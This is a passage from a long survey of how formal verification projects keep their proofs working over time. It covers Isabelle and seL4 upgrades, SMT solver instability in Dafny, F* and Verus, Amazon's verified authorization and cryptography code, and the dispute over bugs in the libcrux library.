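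*Commit Graph*, a copy of the public repository's change log, records that in October 2023 Klein adapted proofs to the new table-update syntax of Isabelle2023, which had also broken entries in the archive. In June 2025, he updated the RISC-V part of the access-control proofs for Isabelle2025. But as of July 2025, another file in the same folder of the seL4 repository had last been edited for Isabelle2020 and had not been edited for any later version. Proofs have to be rerun after a repair, and one automatic run of the seL4 proofs in August 2025 took about three hours.

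The repository does not record working time, and the team has not published how long any Isabelle update took. As a very rough guess, if seL4's million lines broke at the same rate as the archive's, each new version would cause about 500 to 900 failures. The true number could be lower, since some failures in the archive come from changes to other people's entries. It could also be higher if seL4's scripts are more brittle than those in the archive, whose editors ask authors to avoid brittle steps. Many of the repairs would be one-word edits that a script can apply in bulk, so even 900 failures would not imply anything close to the person-year of work that reply capabilities took.

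### Live proofs and dead ones

Smith's distinction between live and dead proofs explains why all these communities repair proofs so promptly. If a proof worked yesterday and fails today, little has changed, and a maintainer can compare the prover's output from the two runs. If it last worked several years ago, any of hundreds of changes to the prover and its libraries may have contributed to the failure. Submitting a failing step to the old version of ACL2 may still help, by showing whether the step used to work.

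The data of Luan and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in skipping versions of Isabelle is facing all the failures at once, with their causes mixed together, rather than the number of failures. The 2021 edition of the archive produced 3,007 failures under the next version, another 2,050 under the one after that and 1,353 more under Isabelle2023. Someone who skipped two versions would therefore face up to about 6,400 failures, while maintainers who upgraded each time dealt with a similar total, about 7,000, in a library that was growing.

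Eberl says that Isabelle proofs outside the archive quickly stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them. His "sad example" is Jeremy Avigad's proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how often prime numbers occur. Rocq's packages are more at risk of this, because Rocq has no archive that works like Isabelle's. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) explains that Rocq's developers normally update only the projects in their own test suite. Researchers can submit other proofs to a public package archive, but its maintainers do very little updating.

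Nobody appears to have counted how many old Rocq or Lean projects still build. The nearest figures come from *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI about a library of 211 Lean projects that AI agents maintain. It reports how many projects failed to compile at each of six upgrades, before any repairs. At the first upgrade, 44 of 59 projects failed, and at the latest, 97 of 191 did. At the four between, the share ranged from 2% to 70%. A single broken line can make a project fail, so these figures don't measure how much work the repairs took. But they suggest that a Lean project without a maintainer could stop compiling with current versions within a few months. It would still compile with the old versions of Lean and Mathlib, as long as somebody had recorded which ones it needs.

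Even a well-kept archive depends on particular people and institutions. Paulson and Nipkow have both retired, and Nipkow's group in Munich, which runs the servers that test the Archive of Formal Proofs, will soon close. Eberl asks who will then host, maintain and pay for the servers. He is optimistic and suggests a non-profit organization, perhaps with funding from companies that use Isabelle in their products, but its form was still undecided in 2025.

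## Automatically proved systems: proofs that fail after harmless changes

Verifiers such as Dafny, F\* and Verus leave most of the proof to an SMT solver, so they have few proof scripts that can break. But they are prone to proof instability, in which a proof search that used to succeed fails after a harmless change, such as renaming a variable. The developers of Komodo, a verified security hypervisor, called this "the most frustrating recurring problem", and *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya et al., 2023) cites their remark as one reason for measuring it.

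### From a program to a query

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, F\* is a functional language designed for proofs, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. All three usually use Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. Dafny translates each method into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and the Boogie verifier produces the formulas for Z3.

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a short Verus example. A function goes through a list of integers *a* and keeps a running upper bound, *ub*. Its specification requires the final *ub* to be at least as large as every element. Verus can't prove on its own that the loop achieves this, so the programmer adds a loop invariant, which states that at the start of round *i*, *ub* is at least as large as every element before position *i*. Verus then has to prove that the invariant holds at the start,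 that each round preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end. It sends each of these to the solver as a separate query.

The query for the second step lists the known facts: for every *j* below *i*, *a*[*j*] ≤ *ub*, and the new bound is the larger of *ub* and *a*[*i*]. It then adds the opposite of what Verus must prove, that some element up to position *i* exceeds the new bound. If the solver finds that these statements can't all be true, the step is proved.

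A person can prove this easily. If the offending position *k* is below *i*, then *a*[*k*] is at most *ub* by the invariant. Otherwise *k* equals *i*, and the new bound is at least *a*[*i*] by definition. Both cases contradict the assumption. But the invariant is a quantified formula, a statement about every *j*, and the solver has to pick *k* out of infinitely many values to apply it to. The real query is also about 6,000 lines long, because Verus includes general facts, many of them also quantified, about lists and other standard constructs.

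Verifiers narrow the choice with patterns. With the pattern *a*[*j*], the solver applies the invariant to a value only after a term of that form has appeared. Applying a formula can create new terms that match further patterns, so solvers also need heuristics for when to stop. These heuristics can make the solver stop before proving a true statement and return "unknown", or spend all its time on irrelevant facts.

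### How order changes the answer

In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) describe a tiny query that shows the problem. In slightly simplified notation, it contains two rules and two facts:

```
Rule A (cost 1):  for every x,  f(x+1) > f(x)
Rule B (cost 3):  for every x,  f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x)
Fact 1:           f(0) > 0
Fact 2:           f(3) < 0
Depth limit:      3
```

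The solver can apply either rule to a value *x* once the term f(*x*) has appeared. Terms in the original query have depth 0. A term created by a rule has the depth of the term that triggered the rule, plus a fixed increment for that rule. The solver does not take any step that would go deeper than 3, since otherwise it could apply rule A forever. Rule B has a larger increment because each use creates two new terms that trigger the rules again.

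Rule A is enough to show that the facts are contradictory. Applying it to 0 creates f(1) at depth 1, and applying it to 1 creates f(2) at depth 2. Applying it to 2 gives f(3) > f(2) at depth 3, which is just within the limit. So f(3) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts fact 2.

Now suppose the solver starts by applying rule B to 0, which creates f(2) at depth 3. If the solver keeps that depth for f(2), it can't apply rule A to 2, because the result would have depth 4. It never derives f(3) > f(2), so it returns "unknown".

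Writing rule B above rule A does not change the query's meaning, but it may lead the solver to try B first. Renaming can have a similar effect if the solver sorts formulas by name, and so can changing the random seed, the number that determines the solver's arbitrary choices.

Like other proof breakage, these failures are visible, and they do not let a faulty program through.

### How common instability is

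Zhou and colleagues collected 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects. Their tool, Mariposa, altered each query by shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols, or changing the random seed. It made 60 variants of each query by each method and gave Z3 one minute per variant.

A query counts as stable if Z3 proves at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it proves fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. Mariposa applies these thresholds using statistical tests at 95% confidence. Sixty variants are enough because a query with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 60 less than 5% of the time. A query also counts as unstable if the three methods classify it differently. Mariposa does not attribute failures to instability when the successful runs took nearly the full minute, because a slightly longer limit might have let the others finish.

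The experiment generated over three million variants and took 578 days of processor time. The table gives the results for Z3 4.12.1, which was then the newest version. The last column counts the queries that were also unstable under the version the project's developers had used.

| Project | Verifier | Queries | Unstable | Share | Unstable under the original version too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
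| Komodo, security hypervisor | Dafny | 2,054 | 103 | 5.0% | 8 |
| Komodo, partial reimplementation | Serval | 773 | 4 | 0.5% | 2 |
| VeriBetrKV, key-value store | Dafny | 5,325 | 155 | 2.9% | 25 |
| VeriBetrKV with linear types | modified Dafny | 5,600 | 175 | 3.1% | 22 |
| DICE\*, secure startup of devices | F\* | 1,536 | 12 | 0.8% | 3 |
| vWasm, sandboxing compiler | F\* | 1,755 | 4 | 0.2% | 0 |

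A few percent of unstable queries is enough to disrupt work on a large project. If a harmless edit to a shared file altered all 103 of Komodo's unstable queries, and each had a 90% chance of still passing, about ten proofs would fail. Developers might then have to repair proofs that they did not write and do not understand.

The differences between projects suggest that programmers can reduce instability. The Serval version of Komodo uses only a logic in which a solver can always, in principle, find the answer. It also leaves out some features, but excluding the queries for those features from the Dafny version only lowers that version's share of unstable queries to 4.3%. The vWasm developers told Zhou and colleagues that they had put a lot of manual work into stability. They switched off the solver's support for nonlinear arithmetic, kept general-purpose facts out of the queries, chose patterns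 by hand and avoided quantifiers where they could.

Simpler remedies were less effective. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds barely changed the share of unstable queries. Dafny and F\* already had options to test a proof with several random seeds, but in the Dafny version of Komodo, 37% of the unstable queries were detected only when Mariposa shuffled them, and 4% only when it changed the seed.

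These figures probably understate the instability developers encounter, because the projects were finished and their authors had already fixed the worst cases. The problem also occurs outside program verifiers and with solvers other than Z3. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on queries from model checking, symbolic execution (a way of exploring all paths through a program) and a solver competition. In random samples, up to 9% of the queries were unstable. Among model-checking queries chosen for their difficulty, the share reached 29% with Z3. The paper defines instability differently from Mariposa, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

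### New solvers and frozen ones

Of the 453 queries that were unstable under the newest Z3, only 60 had been unstable under the version their developers used. All three Dafny projects became noticeably less stable under newer versions of Z3, especially between 4.8.5 (June 2019) and 4.8.8 (May 2020).

Zhou and colleagues traced 285 queries that were stable before this gap and unstable after it. Two of the 1,453 changes made to Z3's code in between accounted for 192 of these queries. The two changes added 26 lines in total and deleted five, and both affected the order in which Z3 arranges the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers had independently found the same two changes while investigating failures in F\*, and they merged a fix.

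Many teams avoid such surprises by freezing the solver version. In 2023, F\* still used Z3 4.8.5, which was four years old, and Dafny had only just moved on from it. Freezing keeps existing proofs working, but repairs accumulate until somebody upgrades, and the project goes without newer features and bug fixes. Some of the unfixed bugs could affect the guarantee itself, since Shah and colleagues point out that verifiers trust the solver's answer without checking a proof of it.

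Frozen versions may also delay the discovery of regressions. If F\* and Dafny users had been running the new versions of Z3 in 2020, they would probably have noticed the effect of those two changes much sooner.

Shah and colleagues report that upgrading Verus from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 in 2026 broke proofs in Verus's standard library, its tests and six projects that depend on it.

Switching to a different solver is harder still. cvc5 could not parse the Dafny queries from Komodo until Zhou and colleagues converted their format, and then it solved about 14% of them. Verifier developers tune their patterns and settings to Z3, and programmers rewrite whatever Z3 fails to prove, so a finished project is tailored to Z3.

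### Attempts to make proofs stable

One promising approach is to remove irrelevant statements from the solver's queries. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) found that at least 96% of the statements in a typical query went unused. When they removed the unused statements, 78% of the unstable queries became stable.

Nobody knows in advance which statements a new proof will need, so the researchers built Shake to estimate them. Shake starts from the property to prove and adds the statements that share a symbol with it, then the statements that share a symbol with those, and so on. It discards everything beyond a certain distance. In the Dafny version of Komodo, the farthest statement a proof needed was typically two steps away, while the query extended to eight. With the distance taken from an earlier successful proof, Shake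 stabilized 30% of the unstable queries on Z3 and 41% on cvc5. Both figures are well short of 78%, and setting the distance this way is possible only for proofs that have succeeded before.

Rewriting every query into a standard form, so that names and order no longer matter, has produced poor results so far. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an attempt that reduced instability by 20% on one set of queries but increased it by 76% on another. Overall, instability rose by 4%. A standard form makes the solver behave consistently when names change, but the solver may handle that form badly.

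Their own tool, Cazamariposas, diagnoses queries already found to be unstable. It compares a variant that passes with one that fails, and counts how often the solver applied each quantified formula. The solver fails in two ways. It either quickly returns "unknown" because it never applied a formula it needed, or runs out of time after applying irrelevant formulas too often. In the older Mariposa queries, the solver typically applied formulas about 4,600 times before a quick failure and 270,000 times before a timeout.

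In one Verus project, a lemma kept failing because of an unrelated function in another package. The developer had already tried and failed to stabilize the lemma by giving it its own query. The file imported 27 packages, so a person would have had little chance of guessing which definition to hide. Cazamariposas identified it, and hiding that one definition made the query stable.

Overall, the tool repaired 431 of 615 unstable queries, or 70%, and 375 of those repairs needed a change to only one formula. The tool repairs only the query, so the programmer still has to find a matching change to the source code. Instability seems less common in Verus projects, where about 1% of queries were unstable. However, *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found that making more background facts available slightly raised instability in most of the Verus projects it tested.

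*A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many failures come from fixable engineering problems in the solver rather than a fundamental limit. The example with rules A and B is one such problem. The paper's solution is for Z3 to record the smaller depth whenever it reaches a known term by a shorter route. In the example, f(2) would then drop from depth 3 to depth 2 once rule A reached it, and the proof would succeed in either order.

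Z3 has included this change since version 5.0. Cebeci and colleagues tested it on 55 of the 60 queries that had been unstable under both old and new versions in Mariposa, with 100 variants of each. "Unknown" answers fell by 94%, from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. Timeouts were already the more common failure, and Cazamariposas had classified 447 of its 545 older unstable queries as timeouts. Projects get the change only if they upgrade to 5.0 or later, so Verus's move to 4.16.0 did not include it.

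Shah and colleagues propose that verifiers have their own, smaller solvers. Their solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3, and produces a checkable proof for every result. On 4,086 Verus queries that its developers had not used while building it, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute. Z3 solved 99.8%, partly because the projects had been developed with it. Shah and colleagues have not yet measured whether Sundance is more stable. It could help with maintenance by letting a verifier's developers decide when the solver changes.

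### Storing what worked

A verifier can also record how it found a proof. Why3, a platform that sends proof tasks to many solvers, stores a proof session that lists, for each task, the steps that prepared the formula and the solver that proved it. After a change to the program, Why3 compares the new tasks with the old ones by their goal shapes, which are compact descriptions of each formula's structure. It can then match a task that has moved or changed slightly to its earlier version, and try the solver and steps that worked last time.

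*The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014) reports that this scheme allowed Why3 to maintain more than 100 program proofs automatically for over two years. A session stores instructions for finding a proof, and these can still fail with a new solver version. The user can then try another solver on the failed task alone, which is difficult in a project tied to Z3.

Leino and Wüstholz added a simpler kind of cache to Dafny. Dafny computes a checksum, a short number that changes with the content, for each method and everything the method depends on. If the checksum is the same as before, Dafny reuses the old result. Editing a comment doesn't rerun the proof, so it can't make an unstable proof fail. They designed the cache to give programmers faster feedback and did not try to protect proofs against changes in Dafny's own components.

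### The authorization engine at Amazon Web Services

The largest production record comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its authorization engine decides whether a customer's policies allow a request and handles a billion calls per second. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how the team spent four years building a replacement in Dafny that behaves like the old engine. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024.

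The team compiled the Dafny program into readable Java so that other engineers could debug it. Before the switch, Chakarov and colleagues checked that the specification matched the old engine's behavior by comparing the two on 10<sup>15</sup> samples from production. In a talk the same year, Amazon Web Services (2024) reported a 65% improvement in performance. One purpose of the proof was to make later changes safer, since engineers could optimize the code and have Dafny confirm that its behavior stayed the same.

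Instability made this harder. According to Donaldson, the engine's developers report that proofs became more brittle as the code grew, enough to delay deployments. He adds that AWS has called instability an obstacle to wider use of Dafny, because code in its production projects stopped verifying after small edits that seemed unrelated. The company has published advice on structuring Dafny programs to reduce the risk. Dafny's `opaque` keyword helps by hiding a function's definition from the solver unless a proof reveals it, which keeps irrelevant facts out of the query.

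A delayed deployment is a different kind of burden from the person-months that the seL4 team counted. The change is finished and correct, but the company can't release it until someone gets the proof to pass in the solver. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, an HCSS abstract for another talk about the engine, mentions that many developers working on the surrounding code are unfamiliar with formal methods. If one of them triggers a spurious failure, a specialist probably has to fix it.

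Cedar, a newer authorization language from AWS, also began with a specification in Dafny. Small changes to the program and minor updates to Dafny or Z3 made its proofs time out, and researchers ported the work to Lean. They accepted longer, more detailed proofs in the hope that these would need less maintenance.

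## Cryptographic libraries: proofs beside code that ships every week

AWS seems to have had much less trouble with the proofs of its cryptographic code than with those of its authorization engine. Since November 2016 it has rechecked some of the cryptographic proofs every time someone changes the code. This is easier for cryptography because the functions are small and public standards define exactly what they compute. For example, the definition of HMAC, which lets the holder of a secret key confirm that nobody has altered a message, takes one line of mathematics. The standards body has revised that definition once since 2002, without changing the function.

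The programs that compute these functions change far more often. Engineers keep rewriting them for speed because servers run them for every connection and each generation of processors brings new instructions worth using. The specification mostly stays the same, whereas much of the work on CompCert came from revising its specification.

Standards do get replaced, though. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* how US agencies announced on December 2, 2026, that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography. The agencies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA told the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. If an algorithm turns out to be weak, a proof that a program computes it correctly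 is still valid but no longer very useful. The replacements, such as ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, need new code and new proofs.

### s2n: from one line of mathematics to C

s2n is Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Dodds, in *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library*, puts it at 6,000 lines of code, compared with 70,000 for the TLS part of OpenSSL, a widely used alternative. Engineers from Amazon and the verification company Galois proved three parts of it: HMAC, the random-number generator, and the handshake, which is the exchange of messages that opens a connection.

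For a key *k*, a message *m* and a hash function *H*, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, the definition of HMAC is

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = *H*((*k* ⊕ *opad*) ‖ *H*((*k* ⊕ *ipad*) ‖ *m*)).

Here *opad* and *ipad* are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The team wrote this definition in Cryptol, a specification language for cryptography, and then used Coq to link it to an existing theorem. The theorem shows that, under some assumptions about *H*, nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random bits.

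Real programs receive a message in pieces, so the C code has separate functions to start with a key, add a piece and finish. A second Cryptol specification describes these functions. To connect it to the one-line definition, the team proved by induction that splitting a message never changes the result. The induction uses three facts: adding an empty piece changes nothing, adding the whole message at once gives the same result as the one-line definition, and adding two pieces in turn has the same effect as joining them first and adding them as one.

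For the last link, a tool called SAW (Software Analysis Workbench) translates each C function into a logical formula and uses automatic solvers to check that it matches the second specification. According to Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, this made it possible to reason about three lines of Cryptol instead of 103 lines of C.

Only this last link depends on the C code, so only SAW has to run after every change. The Coq proofs need rerunning only if the definition of HMAC changes. SAW also doesn't need a script that follows a function's internal steps, so programmers can often rewrite a function's body without anyone touching the proof. They can also add a field to a data structure if it doesn't affect the computation. If they change a function's arguments or the data it computes with, somebody has to edit the SAW script, but the edits are usually small.

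The team gave up some generality for this automation. SAW can't do induction and handles only fixed sizes, so the engineers run it on 108 combinations of six hash functions, three key lengths and six message lengths. They chose the lengths to exercise every branch of the code. The proof covers all possible contents at those lengths but is not a full proof for other lengths. It also assumes that the hash functions are correct. To check the tools, the team runs the same proofs on versions of the code with deliberate mistakes, which SAW should reject.

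By the time the team published its results in 2018, the proofs had run 956 times and needed three manual updates. Each update was ready before reviewers finished with the code change that required it. Many of the 956 runs followed changes to other parts of s2n, so the figures overstate how robust the proofs were. Still, the three small updates took little work compared with the original effort, which was about three months each for HMAC and the random-number generator, and eight for the handshake.

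Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* warns that this works only up to a point. If programmers restructure the code too much, a specialist has to rebuild the proof by hand, even if the new code has no defects. This happened to the HMAC proof in 2025. In *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*, the GitHub user lrstewart reported that s2n had replaced an older set of hashing functions with a newer one, but the proof depended on the exact layout of the old data structures. The report suggested either updating the proof or no longer using s2n's own HMAC code. In April 2025 the issue was still open and unassigned.

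Dodds, Launchbury and Magill had written in *Formal Methods at Scale* that rerunning the proofs on every change kept incorrect code from entering production. That is true only if a failed proof blocks the change, and the open issue suggests that this failure did not. The second option would also have reduced what was proved, because the HMAC in Amazon's general-purpose library is verified with only one hash function, while the s2n proof covered six.

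### AWS-LC and s2n-bignum

AWS-LC is a cryptographic library that Amazon developed from Google's BoringSSL. Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, reports that every change must pass all the proofs before it is merged, which takes about 30 minutes. In 2023 engineers made about 16 proof fixes, or roughly one every three weeks, for 616 proposed changes. Peng calls this a reasonable effort but does not say how many hours the fixes took.

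AWS-LC is harder to verify than s2n because it combines C with assembly for several processors, and no single tool can handle all of it. The tools also become outdated at different rates. When engineers added a proof of AES-GCM, a common encryption method, it needed newer versions of SAW and Z3 than the other proofs used, so they gave it a separate continuous integration job and left the rest on the old versions.

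AWS-LC uses another Amazon library, s2n-bignum, for the arithmetic on very large numbers that many algorithms need. Its functions are hand-written assembly, and Harrison (2024) says in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* that each has a proof. The proofs are written in the proof assistant HOL Light and cover the exact bytes that the processor executes, so nobody has to trust a compiler. According to AWS (2024), the three main assumptions are that the model of the processor matches real ones, that the specification is right, and that HOL Light is sound. Apple's proofs of its own cryptographic code, published in 2026, do assume a correct compiler, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next-gen attacks on encryption*.

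These proofs let engineers try optimizations that would otherwise be risky. Peng reports that throughput for one operation on the elliptic curve Curve25519 rose from 6,497 to 12,868 per second on an Amazon processor after the switch to s2n-bignum. The library has since expanded beyond large-number arithmetic to include a verified version of the disk-encryption method AES-XTS. *Formally verified AES-XTS* explains that the developers first had to simplify the assembly.

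For post-quantum cryptography, AWS-LC has incorporated mlkem-native, an outside project with proofs of both its C and its assembly (Kostic, 2026, *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*). AWS (2026) counts 36 proofs of functional correctness for the ML-KEM assembly and 191 proofs of memory and type safety for the C code. A C function could therefore pass all 191 and still compute the wrong number.

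Amazon's list of verified algorithms has become shorter. In the abstract for Peng's 2024 talk, AWS named SHA-2, HMAC, AES key wrapping, AES-GCM, HKDF, and three groups of elliptic-curve functions. By May 2026, AWS listed only the first four in AWS-LC's introductory file. In a 2025 copy of the verification project's own file, AWS had commented out the rows for the other four without giving a reason. The proofs may have stopped passing, or someone may have decided that the claims were too strong. The commented-out elliptic-curve rows include a caveat that their proofs rely on a different specification of the arithmetic from the one used to verify s2n-bignum, whose code AWS-LC runs.

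### HACL\* and libcrux: writing the proof first

In s2n and AWS-LC, programmers write the code, and the proofs have to be updated to match. HACL\*, a library begun at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, is written mostly in F\* and compiled to C. As long as its developers generate the C only from source that F\* has accepted, the generated code can't include a change that hasn't been verified.

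This moves the maintenance work to the library's developers. Every speedup or bug fix has to start in F\*, and whoever makes it must also be able to repair the proof, which can fail even after a harmless change. Users can read and test the C code, but if they edit it, the proof no longer applies to their version. They have to ask the developers for a change or maintain their own patch.

Bhargavan (2026) says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Firefox and Linux both use code generated from HACL\*, and that the library has benefited from their reviews and tests on many platforms. Firefox's source tree contains a copy of a package from HACL\*'s successor, libcrux, including Cryspen's *Changelog* (2025). To update such a copy, a project has to import each new release, run its own tests and reapply any local patches. Until it does, it still has the old bugs, even if the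 library's developers have already fixed the original code and proved it again.

Bhargavan, who has worked closely on both libraries, describes nine years of HACL\*. The tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F\*, and the generated code also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C. The developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change code and proofs. More often, users found errors in the unverified C, typically on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

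libcrux, developed by the company Cryspen, is written in Rust. Part of it is HACL\* code translated into Rust, with hand-written, unverified functions around it. For newer algorithms such as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, programmers write ordinary Rust and a tool called hax translates it into F\* for verification. Cryspen (2025) gives the sizes as 16,000 lines of Rust, 28,000 lines of generated F\* and about 21,000 lines of hand-written proof. Rust programmers can now change the code themselves, without going through F\*, but this means that the code can get ahead of its proofs again.

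### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer at the firm Symbolic Software, began publishing bugs in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13, two of which other people had found first. He places nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs:

| Part of the libraries | Error | Where it lay |
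|---|---|---|
| Replacement for an Arm instruction | wrong keys and signatures on some processors | unverified code |
| Byte order | messages in Signal's post-quantum protocol failed to decrypt | unverified code |
| X25519 key agreement in hpke-rs | accepted an all-zero shared secret | unverified code |
| Message counter in hpke-rs | restarted after 4.3 billion messages, which can expose their contents | unverified code |
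| ECDSA signatures | accepted a second valid form of every signature | unverified code |
| Ed25519 key generation | lost five bits of randomness | unverified code |
| Decryption in libcrux-psq | crashed on a malformed message | unverified code |
| ML-DSA size check | could never reject a signature | unverified code |
| ML-DSA hint check | tested the previous row's count instead of the current one | unverified code |
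| ML-KEM decompression | wrong rounding constant | specification |
| ML-KEM encryption | missing mathematical step | specification |
| ML-KEM decoding | lemma claimed that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | proof, unchecked by default |
| ML-DSA multiplication | squared the first number instead of multiplying the two | specification of processor instructions |

The ML-DSA size check is a simple example of the first group. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches 130,994 in absolute value. libcrux set the limit at 262,066, but the encoding allows nothing above 131,072, so this check could never reject a signature. A dishonest signer could make signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) traces the mistake to a reorganization of the code in January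 2025. F\* did not catch it because the main functions for signing and verifying signatures were not in the 27 modules that the build listed for F\* to check.

The decompression error was in the specification, while the Rust code was right. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. To expand *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>*d*</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor, 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification always added 1,664, the correct constant for compression. With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) says the result was wrong for every input. That is slightly overstated, because with *d* = 11 zero still expands to zero.

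If F\* had fully compared the code with this specification, the proof would have failed. But the build configured F\* to accept the relevant module without checking it, while the project's status file listed the module as fully verified. The same was true of the module with the false lemma, which the developers had classed as slow to check. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting that turned on checking for the slow modules.

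Kobeissi mainly objects to how Cryspen described the library. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) objects that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance", which a user would take to include signing and key generation. It also criticizes Cryspen for not announcing the Arm bug, which a user had reported in November 2025. An outside volunteer filed the public warning. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen then blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. Cryspen's security advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), published a week after the first findings, credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems the company had fixed.

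Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that verification covers only the verified modules and that bugs in the surrounding code are normal and need ordinary testing. He pointed out that libcrux was a pre-release library whose developers ask users to contact them before relying on it. He acknowledged the Arm bug, which he had introduced, and another in a wrapper around HACL\* code, but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also said the project reverifies all the code before accepting any change.

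The statement about verified code may well be literally true. None of the 13 bugs was in running code that F\* had checked, and the four in specifications and proofs did not make the library compute anything wrong. But "all the code" is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped modules by default, and users of the status file could not tell which modules were skipped, so Kobeissi's criticism holds on this point.

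However, Symbolic Software overstates the multiplication error when it says that proofs built on the wrong definition would pass whether or not the code was right. F\* hid that definition from the solver, which used separately stated rules. By Symbolic Software's own account, those rules describe multiplication correctly. The contradiction needed fixing, but it probably had little effect on the proofs.

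The dispute led to some changes. Bhargavan said that Cryspen was revising its documentation and its policy on advisories, and the company merged fixes for the two ML-DSA code bugs in March. He later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*). Cryspen now says on its product page, *libcrux library*, that it uses verification to eliminate bugs from "large sections" of the code. In June it moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate company, CE Labs (Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), so some accounts use that name for the developers.

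### How the verified share shrinks

A library can lose much of its assurance while all its proofs still pass. Suppose it has 10,000 lines of code, of which 9,000 are verified. If the developers add fast versions for two new processors, each with 5,000 unverified lines, the verified share falls from 90% to 45%. Users with older processors lose nothing, but those with the new ones may run mostly unverified code, much like users of an unverified seL4 configuration.

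Processor-specific code often lacks proofs. The blog flyingpenguin reports that 58.4% of libcrux's deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs, and it singles out the version for Arm processors as a gap. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that AI fully verified the portable version of a production library for $467, but did not cover the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

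Amazon publishes the most detailed account of what its proofs do and don't cover. For each algorithm, it lists the verified functions, processors and tools, and which of 26 defined caveats apply. The entry for AES-GCM, for example, excludes messages that are not a multiple of 16 bytes long and processors with AVX-512, a set of instructions for handling large blocks of data. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's library as in libcrux, but says the two projects differ in how well they document the limits and whether they run the proofs.

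Such a table can still go out of date. In its 2026 introduction to AWS-LC, AWS lists AES-GCM as verified on all supported Intel-type processors, without mentioning the exclusion of AVX-512. Amazon may have since extended the proof, but readers can't tell. libcrux's status file had a similar weakness, since nothing forced it to match the build.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an attribute called "verify" that programmers put in the source code of Microsoft's SymCrypt library to mark what the proofs cover. A build could read such marks, confirm that the checker ran on each marked function, and publish the results for each processor with every release. It could also list every claim that the checker accepted without proof, which would have exposed the skipped modules in libcrux.

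That list would often be more useful than the percentage. Little more than 1% of the code HACL\* ships is unverified C, yet users found bugs in that C code more often than the developers found bugs in the specifications.

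## Distributed systems: specifications with no proof linking them to the code

Amazon's cryptographic proofs link the specification to the code, and a tool compares the two after every change. Many teams that build distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, write formal specifications without such a link. They specify and check a design, then write the product separately in an ordinary programming language. When programmers later change the product, no tool checks the new code against the specification, so specification drift is more likely here than in any of the projects described so far.

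### Checking a design in TLA+

Teams often write these specifications in TLA+, a language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification describes a system by its variables, the values they can start with, and the actions that can change them. Its usual form is

Init ∧ □[Next]

Init describes the starting states, Next lists the actions, and □ means "always". Every step must be one of those actions or leave the variables unchanged.

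Most of the specifications in this section concern consensus protocols, which keep identical copies of data on several computers, called nodes. In Raft, one such protocol, the nodes elect a leader for a numbered term. The leader adds each change to its log and sends it to the other nodes, its followers. Once a majority of nodes has stored the change, the leader can treat it as committed, after which the system must not lose it, even if the leader crashes.

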